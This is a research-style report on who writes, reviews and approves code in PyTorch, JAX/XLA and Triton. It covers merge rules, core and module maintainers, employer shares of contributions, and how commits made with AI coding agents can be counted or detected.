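Many projects squash a pull request when they merge it, combining all of its commits into one. In those projects, engineers don't raise their commit count by splitting a pull request into more commits. Counting merged pull requests instead of commits makes these projects easier to compare with projects that don't squash.

A squashed commit can also have several authors. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) describes the "Co-authored-by" lines that GitHub uses to display additional authors. If two people from different companies write a change together, each company should get credit for half the commit, because giving both full credit would make the shares add up to more than 100%.

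Reverts also inflate the commit count. If a change breaks something, a colleague may revert it and the author may later merge a corrected version, so one improvement produces three commits. For authorship, it makes sense to count only the version that remains. For approvals, both versions should count, because a reviewer accepted each of them.

Bulk reformatting can make someone look like an expert on code they have never read. In the previous section's example of the degree-of-expertise score, the creator of a 1,000-line file scored about 3.93 after two years away. Someone who used a tool to reformat 800 of those lines yesterday would score about 4.71. Analysts should find these commits, which often touch hundreds of files at once, and leave them out of authorship measures.

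### Commits written by AI agents

AI coding agents often work under a person's account. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, found traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 850,157 commits from data collected up to late 2025. Only 28,154 of these, or 3.3%, came from the agent's own account. They identified most of the others through a co-author line or a note in the commit message.

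An analyst should search both the commits and the original pull requests for coding agents, because they reveal different ones. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) covers 932,791 agent-written pull requests from 116,211 repositories. OpenAI's Codex opened 814,522 of them, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 commits that they could attribute to Codex. They explain that squashing commits often removes the agent's name.

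Searching both still misses some agents. *A Dataset of Agentic AI Coding Tool Configurations* (2026) covers 4,738 repositories with settings files for AI coding tools, and 1,346 of them had no commits marked as co-written by AI. Some of those projects may not have used the tools, but developers can also turn the marks off.

Software can't reliably identify agents' unmarked commits either. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested detectors on 2.7 million commits after hiding the agents' signatures. Their most precise detector found about half of the agents' commits, but only 33% of those it flagged were known to be by agents. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test counted every commit without a recognised mark as human. The detectors relied mainly on message length and the size of the change. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages had a median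 of 73 words, compared with 10 for people's. A count of marked commits is therefore a minimum for agents' commits, and a detector's guesses should not change who gets credit.

Employer shares should credit work done with a coding agent to the employer of the person who used it. Claude's co-author line contains an Anthropic email address, so a script that matches addresses to companies could credit Anthropic with work that an NVIDIA engineer requested. GitHub Copilot can also open a pull request from its own account after a maintainer assigns it a task, as *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains. That maintainer's employer should get the credit if the record names the maintainer. Otherwise, the employer is unknown.

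Authorship still shows who submitted or requested such a change, though it may not show who understands it. A co-author line doesn't show how much the agent wrote, and Khosravani and Mockus distinguish commits that an agent wrote from human commits that carry such a line. Later edits can be more informative. Horikawa and colleagues cite one study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had needed further changes, and another in which people made most of the later changes to agent-generated files. Someone who has repeatedly corrected a file by hand probably knows it better than someone who only asked an agent to create it.

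The bus factor should therefore be calculated twice, once with full credit for marked commits and once with none. Suppose A made 60 of a project's 100 commits, 50 of them marked as an agent's work, and B made the other 40 without an agent. With full credit, the bus factor is 1 because A made more than half of the commits. Without the marked commits, it is still 1, but the person the project seems unable to lose is now B, who made 40 of the remaining 50.

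## PyTorch: who writes, reviews and merges

PyTorch's commit messages contain much of the data that an analyst would otherwise have to export from GitHub. When the project's merge bot merges a change, it records the pull request and every approver's username in the commit message. The messages don't show whose approval was needed. For example, *Update CODEOWNERS, merge_rules, and Persons-of-Interest*, which updated the lists of maintainers for distributed training, lists three approvers, although one would have been enough. The messages are also less informative about changes that Meta reviewed internally.

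### From approval to merge

A maintainer must manually start the tests on an outside contributor's pull request, because the tests run the contributor's code on the project's machines. Once the pull request has been approved, someone posts a comment telling the bot to merge it. According to PyTorch's 2022 manual for the bot, this comment triggers a larger set of tests. The bot checks the approvals against the merge rules, waits for the required tests and merges the change. *Why use PyTorchBot?* explains that GitHub long lacked a merge queue, a feature that lines up approved changes and merges them in turn, and that PyTorch had too many changes to manage without one.

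Maintainers still have to come back hours later to look at the test results. In *mergedog* (2026), Edward Yang, a core maintainer at Meta who writes under the username ezyang, described a tool that does this work. The tool starts the tests on an approved pull request and has Claude, Anthropic's AI model, examine any failures. Claude either commits a fix or concludes that the change didn't cause them. Once the tests pass, the tool posts a summary of Claude's work and waits for a person to give the merge command. In one case, a formatting problem and a crash under Python 3.14 held up a contributor's change. Claude corrected two files in about four minutes, avoiding an exchange with the contributor that could have taken days.

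For security, the tool trusts only the exact version that the maintainer approved and any commits that Claude makes, and it stops if an untrusted person adds a commit. The merged code can therefore include lines written after the maintainer approved the change, which a count of approvals would not show.

### The merge rules

PyTorch's merge rules from 2022 have 21 entries. Each one lists file patterns, the people who may approve changes to matching files, and the checks that must pass. The entry for distributed training has ten approvers and 16 patterns, including `torch/distributed/**`, which matches everything in that directory. Nearly all entries require the same three checks: the licence agreement, code style and a standard set of tests.

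The entries name 49 people, two teams and a bot. The bot could approve new pinned versions of three related projects, including Google's XLA compiler, so no person had to approve those updates. For XLA, the rules required only an XLA build and an XLA test from the standard set, plus the licence and style checks.

Two of the entries apply to every file in the repository. One names the four core maintainers of the time, and the other, called "superuser", includes a team of Meta employees called "metamates". The rules don't list the team's members, so an outsider can't use them to work out everyone who is permitted, and the 49 people named are only a minimum.

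Broad patterns also give some people more power than their role suggests. The entry for build and test systems matches everything in the `.github` directory, which contains the merge rules, so its approvers could approve changes to the list of approvers. The entry also matches everything in `tools`, including `tools/autograd`, which contains code for automatic differentiation (calculating gradients in the backward pass).

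PyTorch has since added people outside Meta to more of its merge rules. The commit that let Quansight's linear-algebra experts approve changes contrasted its rule with the superuser entry, which admitted only Meta employees. *Add merge_rule for "functorch" module (#96657)* did the same for functorch, a PyTorch component that transforms functions, for example to compute derivatives of derivatives. The commit warned that its file patterns were incomplete because functorch developers often also modify PyTorch's core. Those changes still need an approver with wider permissions.

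PyTorch uses its *CODEOWNERS* file only to notify people about changes. GitHub lets projects require approval from the "code owners" of each file, but PyTorch's copy opens with a notice that merges don't require it. In a 2024 version, two people are listed for automatic differentiation and nine accounts for updates to the pinned version of Triton. Core maintainers and Meta's superusers can approve changes to this code without being listed. Maintainers have to keep this file, the merge rules and the public list of maintainers consistent by hand, which was the purpose of the distributed-training commit with three approvers.

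### Forced merges and reverts

A forced merge skips the tests. The bot's manual describes it as merging "without checking anything", but the merge command is for accepted pull requests, so a forced merge apparently still needs an approval. The manual doesn't limit forced merges to a particular group. Anyone who forces a merge must give a reason, so analysts could count forced merges by searching the comments. A milder option ignores tests that have already failed but waits for the rest.

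ezyang describes using a forced merge on a change with seven failures. Three builds for CUDA 13.0 had failed because of a network timeout, one test had run for more than 30 minutes, and three test jobs had hit the same known unreliable test. Claude concluded that none of the failures involved the changed files. ezyang read this explanation, found it reasonable and forced the merge. The judgment was probably right, but the three CUDA builds had stopped before compiling anything, so they could not have caught a compilation error in the new code.

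In 2022, only Meta employees could tell the bot to revert a merged change. This weakened the safeguard that an expert may revert a change approved by a non-expert, because an expert at Nvidia, for example, would have had to ask someone at Meta or send an ordinary pull request to undo it.

### Reviews inside Meta

Meta keeps its own copy of PyTorch, and its engineers can review changes internally with a tool called Phabricator. Changes move both ways between this copy and GitHub. According to PyTorch's archived notes, only Facebook employees could complete a merge in the early years because every merge also had to update the internal copy.

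Meta's internal review leaves traces in PyTorch commits, including the one that gave the "metamates" team its permissions so that Meta could coordinate merges between Phabricator and GitHub. That change started as a GitHub pull request. The commit's "Pulled By" line gives the username of the person who imported it into Meta's system, "Reviewed By" lists two reviewers, and "Differential Revision" gives the number of the internal review. The commit also includes an identifier from the tool that exports code to GitHub. PyTorch's merge script contains a search pattern for the "Differential Revision" line, which an analyst can reuse to find these changes.

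The public can see who reviewed such a change, but not what they wrote, whether they asked for corrections or what Meta's internal tests found. A count based only on GitHub approvals misses these reviewers, most of whom work for Meta, so it understates the company's share. For example, if Meta employees approved 35 of 70 changes on GitHub and all of another 30 internally, GitHub's records alone would put Meta's share at 50%, but it would actually be 65%. An analyst can correct this by adding the "Reviewed By" names, counting anyone who reviewed the same change in both systems only once.

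### Core and module maintainers

The core maintainers have the final say on technical decisions and, under PyTorch's governance rules, administer the project's GitHub organisation. There were seven core maintainers when PyTorch announced the appointment of Alban Desmaison and Piotr Bialecki. Five worked at Meta, one at Nvidia and one at Fireworks AI, an AI infrastructure company. Core maintainers hold the position as individuals, so they keep it when they change jobs.

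At least two of the five have since left Meta, so at most three of the seven core maintainers still work there. PyTorch's co-founder Soumith Chintala announced his departure in November 2025 (*leaving meta and pytorch*), and the 2.14 release announcement lists another core maintainer as an employee of Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. In May 2026, the core maintainers voted to replace Chintala with Desmaison as their lead (PyTorch, *Lead Core Maintainer Change*). The lead decides when the others can't reach a consensus.

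PyTorch's maintainer list for version 2.6, eight releases before 2.14, names the same seven core maintainers and, counting each person once, 54 active module maintainers. Four people are in both groups, so the total is 57. Desmaison was responsible for six modules and Yang for five. Eight modules, including sparse tensors and Windows, had only emeritus maintainers. By June 2026, PyTorch's updated list showed active maintainers again for two of the eight, multiprocessing and the C++ interface.

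Neither list gives employers, but the 2.14 announcement does for some of the same people. The June list names four maintainers for TorchDynamo, the first stage of PyTorch's compiler, and in September PyTorch listed Meta as the employer of all four. This group's elephant factor and Herfindahl index are therefore both 1.

PyTorch's rules require a pull request to appoint a maintainer for the module that covers builds and tests. The pull request must add the person to both the maintainer list and the merge rules, stay open for at least two business days, and receive a net three votes in favour from current maintainers. The June list has five maintainers for this module, so three of them can appoint a sixth if the other two don't object.

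### Commits, contributors and employers

PyTorch states the number of commits and contributors in each release announcement. The figures for version 2.10 come from its announcement, and those for 2.13 also appear in the Korean PyTorch user group's *PyTorch 2.13 출시 공지* (2026).

| Version | Commits | Contributors | Commits per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 4,160 | 536 | 7.8 |
| 2.13 | 3,328 | 526 | 6.3 |
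| 2.14 | 2,995 | 487 | 6.1 |

Many people contribute to several releases, so adding up the contributors to each release would count them more than once. The averages are also a poor measure of what a typical contributor does, since a few full-time engineers can write hundreds of commits while many others write one.

The announcements don't divide these totals by employer, and there appears to be no published breakdown of recent commits or approvals. Osborne and colleagues' data on PyTorch ends in September 2022, the month Meta published *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022). It therefore doesn't cover any change in the balance after Meta gave up formal ownership.

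The 2.14 announcement is a partial substitute, because it credits people for specific pull requests and usually names their employers. The table counts the pull requests credited in the sections on performance and core features, and in the first seven entries on distributed training.

| Employer | Performance and core features | Distributed training |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 19 | 24 |
| Hugging Face | 9 | 0 |
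| Thinking Machines Lab | 5 | 0 |
| Apple | 3 | 0 |
| OpenTeams | 3 | 0 |
| Six other companies | 8 | 0 |
| No employer given | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 52 | 24 |

For performance and core features, Meta's share is between 37% and 46%, depending on who employs the people behind the last five pull requests. The elephant factor is 2 in either case, because Meta and Hugging Face together account for more than half. For distributed training, the elephant factor is 1.

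These 76 pull requests are a small and unrepresentative part of a release with nearly 3,000 commits. The announcement covers only selected features, and big features are more likely to come from full-time teams. The tally also leaves out AMD's GPU software, to which AMD presumably contributes most. According to PyTorch's forum announcement, names came from GitHub profiles, or usernames where a profile gave no name. Most importantly, the credits show only who wrote the code, and an Apple engineer's pull request may still have needed approval from someone at Meta.

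### The parts that large training runs use most

Four parts of PyTorch matter most to a large training run: distributed training, which coordinates the GPUs; automatic differentiation; the Inductor compiler, which generates kernels; and the CUDA code that runs on Nvidia's chips. The table compares the 2022 merge rules with the maintainers listed at version 2.6.

| Part | Approvers in its own merge rule, 2022 | Active maintainers, version 2.6 |
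|---|---|---|
| Distributed training | 10 | 6 |
| Automatic differentiation | No separate rule | 3 |
| Inductor compiler | No separate rule | 5 |
| CUDA code | No general rule | 4 |

Yang belongs to two of these groups, so 17 people held the 18 positions. The four core maintainers who weren't among them bring the number of publicly named people responsible for these parts at version 2.6 to 21. However, Meta's superuser team could make the number of permitted approvers much larger.

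**Distributed training** has the most maintainers of the four. The number of active maintainers rose from seven in PyTorch's March 2026 list to nine in June, partly because one emeritus maintainer returned. Turnover has been high. Of the ten people whom the 2022 rules allowed to approve changes to this code, four were active maintainers in June 2026 and six were emeritus.

Meta employees wrote all 24 credited pull requests for distributed training, and one of the nine maintainers wrote 16 of them. They include a new system for exchanging data between GPUs through NCCL and a way to rebuild a group of machines after one fails, without restarting the whole job. Another Meta engineer worked on the rules for splitting operations across GPUs, which now cover 1,239 operations, up from 585 in January 2026. Careful review of these rules matters because an error in one could make a training run compute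 the wrong numbers without crashing.

A more varied group of people writes the **automatic differentiation** code. The 2.14 announcement credits three pull requests for new ways to control how PyTorch records gradients, one each by Yang, an engineer at Cisco and someone without a listed employer. At version 2.6, however, the module had only three active maintainers, two of them core maintainers. In 2022 its main directories had no merge rule of their own, so an expert who wasn't a core maintainer couldn't approve changes there.

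A small change to the Inductor compiler can affect many training jobs. Users previously had to turn on a feature that lets GPUs communicate and compute at the same time. Two pull requests by a Meta engineer made it the default in PyTorch 2.14, so upgrading can change the schedule of a laboratory's compiled training jobs even if nobody there edits the training code. The announcement's three entries on Inductor performance cite eight pull requests, of which six came from Meta, one from Nvidia and one from someone without a listed employer.

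Responsibility for **CUDA code** is more evenly divided between companies. According to the 2.14 announcement, two of the four maintainers at version 2.6 worked for Meta. Another, Bialecki, worked for Nvidia when he became a core maintainer, so Nvidia had someone who could approve changes to any file, not just to code for its own chips. The 2022 rules had no general entry for CUDA, so only the core maintainers and Meta's superusers could approve changes to CUDA code, except in specialised areas such as Fourier transforms and one compiler for fused kernels.

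A few approvers can keep up with hundreds of contributors because contributors spread their work over dozens of modules and most submit only a few changes per release. If a tenth of the commits in 2.14, or about 300, changed the distributed code, and the nine maintainers shared the reviews equally, each would approve around 33 changes over about two months, or four a week. If two people did most of the reviewing, each would have to approve nearly 20 a week, which is still possible if many of the changes are small. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about the size of the covering set from the number of contributors to a release. The number of contributors can double without any new approvers, which leaves the existing approvers with more to review.

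### How much Meta still decides

Meta's employees probably still approve most changes. The superuser entry let any member of Meta's team approve a change to any file, whereas most people outside Meta needed a rule for their own area. Meta also employs all four TorchDynamo maintainers, and its employees wrote all the highlighted work on distributed training in the table. Counting reviews in Meta's internal system would increase its share of approvals.

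But other companies now have more authority than they did when only Facebook employees could merge. The PyTorch Foundation's first governing body had representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia as well as Meta. PyTorch's 2026 conference slides describe the framework as the "path to market for training hardware" and give this as the reason that companies such as Nvidia, AMD, IBM and Google take part. A chipmaker needs PyTorch to run well on its products, so it has a strong incentive to pay engineers to work on PyTorch. However, a seat on the governing body doesn't include the right to approve code, which comes from the merge rules.

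PyTorch's rules give chip companies authority to approve changes in some areas. The area for AMD's GPU software has two active maintainers, one with "amd" in their username. In 2022, one of the two approvers for autocast had "intel" in their username. Autocast runs suitable operations in lower precision to save time and memory. Usernames are weak evidence of a current employer, but they suggest that a company has the most influence over code for its own chips. Autocast is an exception, because training runs use it on many kinds of hardware.

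Job changes are also spreading authority beyond Meta. The core maintainer who moved to Thinking Machines Lab could keep the right to approve changes to every file, so the lab gained that influence without years of contributions. This makes training runs less dependent on one employer, but the maintainer is still just as hard to replace.

Meta's employees probably still approve most changes to TorchDynamo and distributed training. They plausibly approve most changes to PyTorch as a whole too, but authorship and maintainer lists can't establish this. An analyst could find out by extracting the "Approved by" and "Reviewed By" lines from a year of commits and researching the employers of the most frequent approvers. Counting compiler, distributed, differentiation and CUDA changes separately would make the result most useful, because many changes for Apple or AMD hardware could lower Meta's overall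 share without changing who approves the code used in training on Nvidia GPUs.

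## JAX and XLA: review inside Google

The decisive review of changes to Google's JAX and its compiler, XLA, takes place in Google's internal systems. Their public commits therefore generally don't list the people who approved a change, while PyTorch's usually do. Outsiders can count the people who write code for JAX and XLA, but they can't calculate a covering set for either project.

### What each project does

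JAX fills the same role as PyTorch. A researcher writes a model as ordinary Python functions, and JAX computes the gradients for the backward pass. It can also spread the computation over thousands of chips. According to the project's README, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, programmers can have the compiler split the arrays automatically, specify the split themselves, or control each device and its communication by hand.

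XLA compiles JAX programs for GPUs and TPUs, Google's own AI chips, much as TorchInductor and Triton do for PyTorch. It combines operations into shared kernels to reduce memory traffic. When XLA's kernels aren't fast enough, engineers can write their own in Pallas, JAX's tool for custom GPU and TPU kernels. Pallas is in the JAX repository, so changes to it go through the same review as the rest of JAX.

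XLA is governed separately from JAX. According to JAX's *About the project*, the JAX core team decides what goes into JAX, while the OpenXLA project maintains XLA and PJRT, the software through which JAX manages devices and memory. New XLA code reaches JAX when a commit updates the XLA version that JAX uses. SemanticDiff, a site for reading code changes, shows two of these updates among about a dozen JAX commits from 2025, both under the name of a Google automation account. As with PyTorch's pinned version of Triton, one small commit can bring in many changes that other people reviewed.

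### From GitHub into Google's repository

An outside contributor to JAX signs Google's licence agreement and opens a pull request on GitHub, where public tests run. After the review, a JAX maintainer labels the pull request "pull ready", which starts a larger set of tests, some on GPUs and TPUs that GitHub's standard service doesn't offer. According to JAX's contribution guide, the public can't see the detailed results, so the maintainer has to tell the contributor what failed.

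The code then has to enter Google's internal repository. Google moves it with Copybara, a tool that copies code between repositories and makes changes such as reformatting on the way. Copybara requires one repository to be authoritative, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Copybara*, and for XLA that is the internal one. The GitHub version is a public mirror of code that Google reviews and merges internally.

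For an XLA pull request, the steps after approval on GitHub are:

1. Copybara imports the change into Google's internal review system.
2. Internal tests run, using code that belongs to Google and to other hardware vendors.
3. A Google employee reports any failures to the contributor and describes what needs fixing.
4. Once the change passes, Google submits it to the internal repository.
5. Copybara exports it to GitHub as a new commit under the contributor's name and closes the original pull request.

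GitHub shows whether the internal checks are running, have passed or have failed, but not what they tested. OpenXLA's *Copybara quirks* warns that the exported commit may differ from the pull request because of automatic changes. Copybara also doesn't mark the pull request as merged, so a script that treats every closed, unmerged pull request as rejected would exclude successful contributions to XLA.

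JAX's documentation describes the import in less detail, but its commits show that contributions pass through Google's systems. *How to Contribute*, a guide for the related library Orbax, describes a similar process. Automation imports a new pull request into Google's review system, a team member reviews it, and the GitHub copy merges automatically after internal approval.

### What a synchronized commit reveals

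In 2025, an outside contributor's pull request added JAX support for a form of attention from Nvidia's cuDNN library. The merge commit's message, shown in SemanticDiff's *Merge pull request #28872 from Cjkkkk:jax_cudnn_sdpa_mla*, contains the pull request number, the contributor's username and a revision number from Google's internal repository. Outsiders can use the pull request number to find the public discussion, but they can't look up the internal revision to find out who approved the change inside Google.

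The public record can show even less about changes that start inside Google. For example, a dataset on Hugging Face includes two commits from September 2023. One, an XLA change from a GitHub pull request, kept its author's name and AMD email address. The other started inside Google and lists its author as "A. Unique TensorFlower", a placeholder that has more commits to XLA than any named engineer, by Ecosyste.ms' count.

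| Origin of the change | Author in public | Approver in public |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request from outside Google | The contributor | Anyone who approved it on GitHub, but not an internal reviewer |
| Internal change under an engineer's name | The engineer | Usually nobody |
| Internal change under a placeholder | Nobody | Usually nobody |

Meta's exported PyTorch commits are more informative than Google's because they include a "Reviewed By" line. Google's guidance on crediting contributors, *AUTHORS File*, calls the commit log "the most accurate record of their work". That description is fair for outside contributors, but not for employees whose changes appear under a placeholder.

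Copybara also opens pull requests on GitHub for changes that Google's engineers made internally. SemanticDiff's *Replace tsl_gpu_library with cc_library in XLA BUILD files* shows one such XLA pull request from December 2025 while it was still open, with one assignee and no public reviews. The assignee may have been the author, the reviewer or someone else.

Most pull requests are of this kind. In the year to late May 2026, bots opened 1,947 of the 2,399 JAX pull requests indexed by Ecosyste.ms (*jax*), or 81%, and 3,289 of the 3,483 indexed for XLA, or 94%. Copybara opened nearly all of the bots' pull requests over the projects' whole history. The index is incomplete, so these shares are approximate, but counting only approvals on GitHub would clearly miss most of the reviewing.

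JAX's development is somewhat more open than XLA's. Four of JAX's six most prolific committers are also among those who open the most pull requests on GitHub, where others can read the discussion. None of XLA's most prolific committers is on the equivalent list, and they seem to do most of their work inside Google.

### Who can give the final approval

The JAX core team doesn't publish a list of its members or name a leader. It has kept its decision-making simple in order to move quickly and has no designated owners for particular areas, though it says it may add them later. The README's suggested citation names 11 authors, but it is for the 2018 release and doesn't show who can approve changes now. *jax-ml/jax* (2026), an automated report on the repository's health, found no *CODEOWNERS* file in JAX in April, and Ecosyste.ms listed none for XLA in May 2025. Google may well have internal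 rules about who owns which files, but the public copies of the code don't contain them.

OpenXLA once planned to govern XLA much as PyTorch is governed. Its governance text, which drew on PyTorch's, provided for module maintainers, core maintainers and a lead, who would all hold their positions as individuals. Only Google employees could trigger a merge into XLA, but OpenXLA described their role as "janitorial", meaning that they would promptly merge what the maintainers had approved. Google was also working to let outsiders merge. OpenXLA later marked the text as deprecated and, by May 2026, had archived the repository that contained it.

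Under the rules in force in November 2026, Google can reject a change to XLA even after a co-maintainer from a partner company has approved it. OpenXLA names nine of these co-maintainers, who check their own teams' pull requests before Google does. Their approval gets a change reviewed sooner, and Google's XLA team aims to review and merge approved changes within three business days in half of cases and within five in 80%. OpenXLA's contribution guide lets the team reject a change on technical, architectural or stylistic grounds or because it fails internal tests, though Google promises to explain its reasons.

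Judging by their usernames, two of the nine co-maintainers are among the six people with the most commits to XLA, and one of them ranks first. Even contributors with this much experience need Google's consent to change the compiler.

No outsider can give final approval for changes to XLA. The same is probably true of JAX, because its pull requests also pass through Google's internal repository, although the JAX team doesn't state such a rule. StableHLO, the format in which frameworks hand programs to compilers such as XLA, is a partial exception. According to the deprecated governance text, its developers could merge pull requests directly on GitHub. But in 2022, OpenXLA's *StableHLO Governance* gave Google engineers technical leadership for a start-up phase. In 2024, the OpenXLA rules for changing the format still required approval from Google's maintainers.

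### Contributors and employers

JAX and XLA both have many public commits. The figures below are from late May 2026, and the last two rows are calculated from Ecosyste.ms' lists of the 30 most active accounts in each repository.

| | JAX | XLA |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 27,093 | 45,508 |
| Committers | 984 | 909 |
| Commits in the past year | 6,854 | 10,596 |
| Committers in the past year | 295 | 342 |
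| Commits under the main placeholders | 2,340 (9%) | 10,586 (23%) |
| People who wrote half of the other commits | 6 | At least 35 |

The last row is the bus factor by share of contributions, excluding the placeholders. JAX depends on far fewer authors than XLA, even though slightly more people have committed to it. The figure covers each project's whole history, but we can estimate it for recent JAX work by comparing two snapshots of the repository taken a little over a year apart. JAX gained 7,252 commits in that time, and seven or eight people wrote half of those that carry a person's name, so the founders' early work doesn't fully explain the concentration.

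The automated health report also gives JAX a bus factor of 6 and rates this as healthy. However, it counts Google's automation account as a person, so its figure matches the table's only by coincidence.

Three people are also on both projects' lists of the most active accounts. One of them is JAX's most prolific author, who ranks third among XLA's named authors. If that person left, JAX and XLA would both lose someone who knew them well.

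OpenXLA lists Alibaba, Amazon Web Services, AMD, Apple, Arm, Intel, Meta and Nvidia as companies that build XLA with Google. The JAX core team mentions frequent contributions from Nvidia and from Alphabet, Google's parent company. Neither project publishes each employer's share of commits. Ecosyste.ms doesn't either, because it hides most of each email address, and the visible part of most addresses, "g****m", fits both google.com and gmail.com. An analyst could get full addresses from the Git history but would still have to decide how to count commits made under placeholder names. Crediting them to Google seems reasonable, since outside contributors normally keep their names, and would raise Google's share of XLA commits by up to 23 percentage points.

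All final approvals of XLA changes come from one company, so the elephant factor, the Herfindahl index and the effective number of employers are all 1. These figures would stay the same even if Nvidia and AMD wrote most of the code for GPUs.

### A single gate and a possibly stricter one

Internal review makes Google a common point of failure for every laboratory that trains with JAX. A reorganisation could remove many reviewers at once. Google's management could stop accepting a type of change, and partners who disagreed would have no vote. If an intruder could submit code to the internal repository, Copybara might publish it without prior public discussion.

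But the same arrangement may keep out more bad changes than public review would. An attacker who took over a co-maintainer's account couldn't merge anything into XLA, whereas in PyTorch one account with the right permissions is enough to approve a change. Partners' code also gets two reviews, so the Google reviewer may catch a flaw that the co-maintainer missed.

OpenXLA's published standards require a review of every submission, including those from project members. A bug fix should come with a test that fails on the old code. Reviewers generally don't accept a promise to fix a problem in a later pull request, and OpenXLA applies this rule inside Google too. TensorFlow's *Code Reviews Guide*, an older document by the XLA team, contrasts this approach with projects whose reviewers finish a "mostly correct" change themselves. JAX requires a human to read and approve every contribution and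 bans AI agents that submit pull requests on their own. XLA accepts AI-generated code if the author labels it and understands it in detail.

Internal tests catch failures that public tests miss, but not every failure means that the code was bad. Copybara's automatic changes can break harmless code, and JAX's guide mentions that some numerical tests simply need a different tolerance on TPUs. OpenXLA calls its reviewers "already overloaded" and complains that AI-generated pull requests add to their work. As in any project, strict review rules don't guarantee that reviewers read the code carefully.

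To find out whether Google's review is stricter, one would have to compare results, such as how often reviewers reject changes and how many faulty changes get through. Google has published the rules, the names of the co-maintainers and the target times for merging. It hasn't published who can approve changes internally, how many approvals each change needs, whether anyone can skip the tests in an emergency, or how often a change fails. OpenXLA planned to check its merge times every month but report them only to the partner teams.

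The extra tests and second review probably make XLA's process stricter about ordinary bugs than PyTorch's minimum of one approval, at least for partners' code. There is less reason to assume this for changes by Google's own engineers, which make up much of the code and leave the fewest public traces. Careful review also would not protect other laboratories from a decision by Google itself.

Google could answer some of these questions without naming its employees. It could give each approver a random code and include the same code each time that person approves an exported commit. Outsiders could then calculate the covering set for JAX, XLA and Pallas, and see whether the same few people approve changes to all three.

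## Triton: who approves changes to the GPU compiler

Triton compiles many of the kernels that PyTorch programs run on GPUs, and OpenXLA keeps a copy of it for XLA. Triton's developers submit changes as pull requests on GitHub, so outsiders can see more of the review than they can for XLA, but few people have authority over which changes are accepted. In January 2025, eight people were responsible for both the shared compiler and the code that targets Nvidia's chips, and at least four of them worked for OpenAI.

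### From Python to GPU code

A Triton programmer describes what should happen to a block of data, not what each GPU thread should do. To add two long lists of numbers, for example, the programmer writes a short Python function that loads a block from each list, adds them and stores the result. The GPU runs many copies of this function at once, each on a different block. The compiler decides how to divide a block among the threads, how to arrange the memory accesses and how to use the chip's matrix-multiplication units. *Xe-Forge* (2026) describes these tasks as error-prone when programmers do them by hand.

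The compiler works in four steps, which *ML-Triton, A Multi-Level Compilation and Language Extension to Triton GPU Programming* (2025) sets out:

1. It translates the Python function into Triton IR, an internal form of the program whose operations still apply to whole blocks.
2. It converts this into TritonGPU IR by giving each block a layout, which determines the threads that hold each number, and then optimises the program.
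3. It converts the result into the internal format of LLVM, a large open-source collection of compiler components.
4. LLVM and the chip maker's own tools produce the machine code.

A mistake in the second step could make a thread read the wrong number. The researcher's Python would still be correct, so rereading it wouldn't reveal the problem. *Linear Layouts* (2025) explains that matrix multiplication on Nvidia's Tensor Cores uses a special layout. An error in handling that layout could corrupt attention kernels and leave simple addition intact. An error in the first step could affect almost any kernel.

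Triton compiles kernels on the user's machine, so upgrading Triton can change a training program's machine code even if nobody has edited the program.

### From a doctoral project to OpenAI

Philippe Tillet started Triton in 2018, two years before he completed a PhD at Harvard on compilers for GPUs. According to Nvidia's biography of Tillet, he was frustrated by how hard it was to write programs in CUDA that search for the fastest way to multiply matrices. He joined OpenAI full time in 2020 to continue the project.

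Tillet was still at OpenAI in July 2026, when AMD reported that he had appeared at one of its events to discuss Triton. Triton's *Governance Structure* names him as lead core maintainer. The lead decides when the other core maintainers can't agree, and confirms or removes core maintainers, so one OpenAI employee has considerable influence over who approves changes.

OpenAI also uses the compiler in its own work. Tillet said at the AMD event that it remains a powerful tool for research, where engineers need to write kernels quickly. OpenAI developed Gluon, a language that gives programmers more control over the GPU, for work where the kernels' speed matters more, such as running finished models.

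### Who is responsible for each part

The table shows the maintainers named in Triton's governance rules. The list of core maintainers dates from January 2025, and the other lists date from 2024. A backend is the part of the compiler that produces code for one kind of chip.

| Part | Named maintainers | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Shared compiler | 8 core maintainers | Main repository |
| Nvidia backend | The same 8 | Main repository |
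| AMD backend | 1 module maintainer | Main repository |
| Interpreter and profiler | 1 for both, who is also a core maintainer | Main repository |
| Intel backend | 2 | Outside the main repository |
| CPU backend | 2 | Outside the main repository |

Nvidia has no module maintainer for its own backend. Its engineers worked with OpenAI to support Blackwell chips, and Nvidia promoted the results in 2025, but the core maintainers own that code. A lab that trains on Nvidia GPUs therefore depends on the same eight people for both the shared compiler and the backend.

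Lei Zhang maintains the AMD backend and can supervise changes to it without waiting for the core team to develop every part. But the core maintainers can veto Zhang's decisions and can also decide to remove a module from the main repository. Intel's developers have more independence because their backend is outside the repository, where Triton's governance rules don't apply. However, they can't rely on Triton's maintainers to keep the Intel backend working when the shared compiler changes.

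A numerical error in the AMD backend shouldn't affect a job on Nvidia chips. Sabotage might, because the standard Triton package supports both.

Core maintainers readily accept bug fixes that come with tests, and usually accept performance improvements if the gain justifies the added complexity. They judge changes to the compiler's design case by case and expect to accept few from outsiders. The Triton project also encourages corporate contributors to have senior colleagues review their work first. The public record may therefore omit some reviewers at companies such as AMD, though these colleagues don't make the final decision.

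Nobody appears to have published the smallest number of people whose approvals cover 80% of Triton's changes, but the governance rules allow an estimate of the maximum. If only the eight core maintainers approve changes to the shared compiler, at most seven are needed, because leaving out the one who is the sole approver of the fewest changes would lose no more than an eighth of them. The actual number is probably smaller, since people rarely divide reviews equally. For the AMD backend, it could be one if Zhang approves at least 80% of the changes.

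More people could have permission to merge changes than the table suggests, because the governance rules assign responsibilities but don't list the accounts with merge rights. Triton also has a *CODEOWNERS* file which, unlike PyTorch's, could be binding.

### Contributors and employers

By August 2024, Triton had 2,415 commits from 330 people, according to Ecosyste.ms. The Linux Foundation, which defines contributors more broadly, counts 2,917 contributors and 526 organisations.

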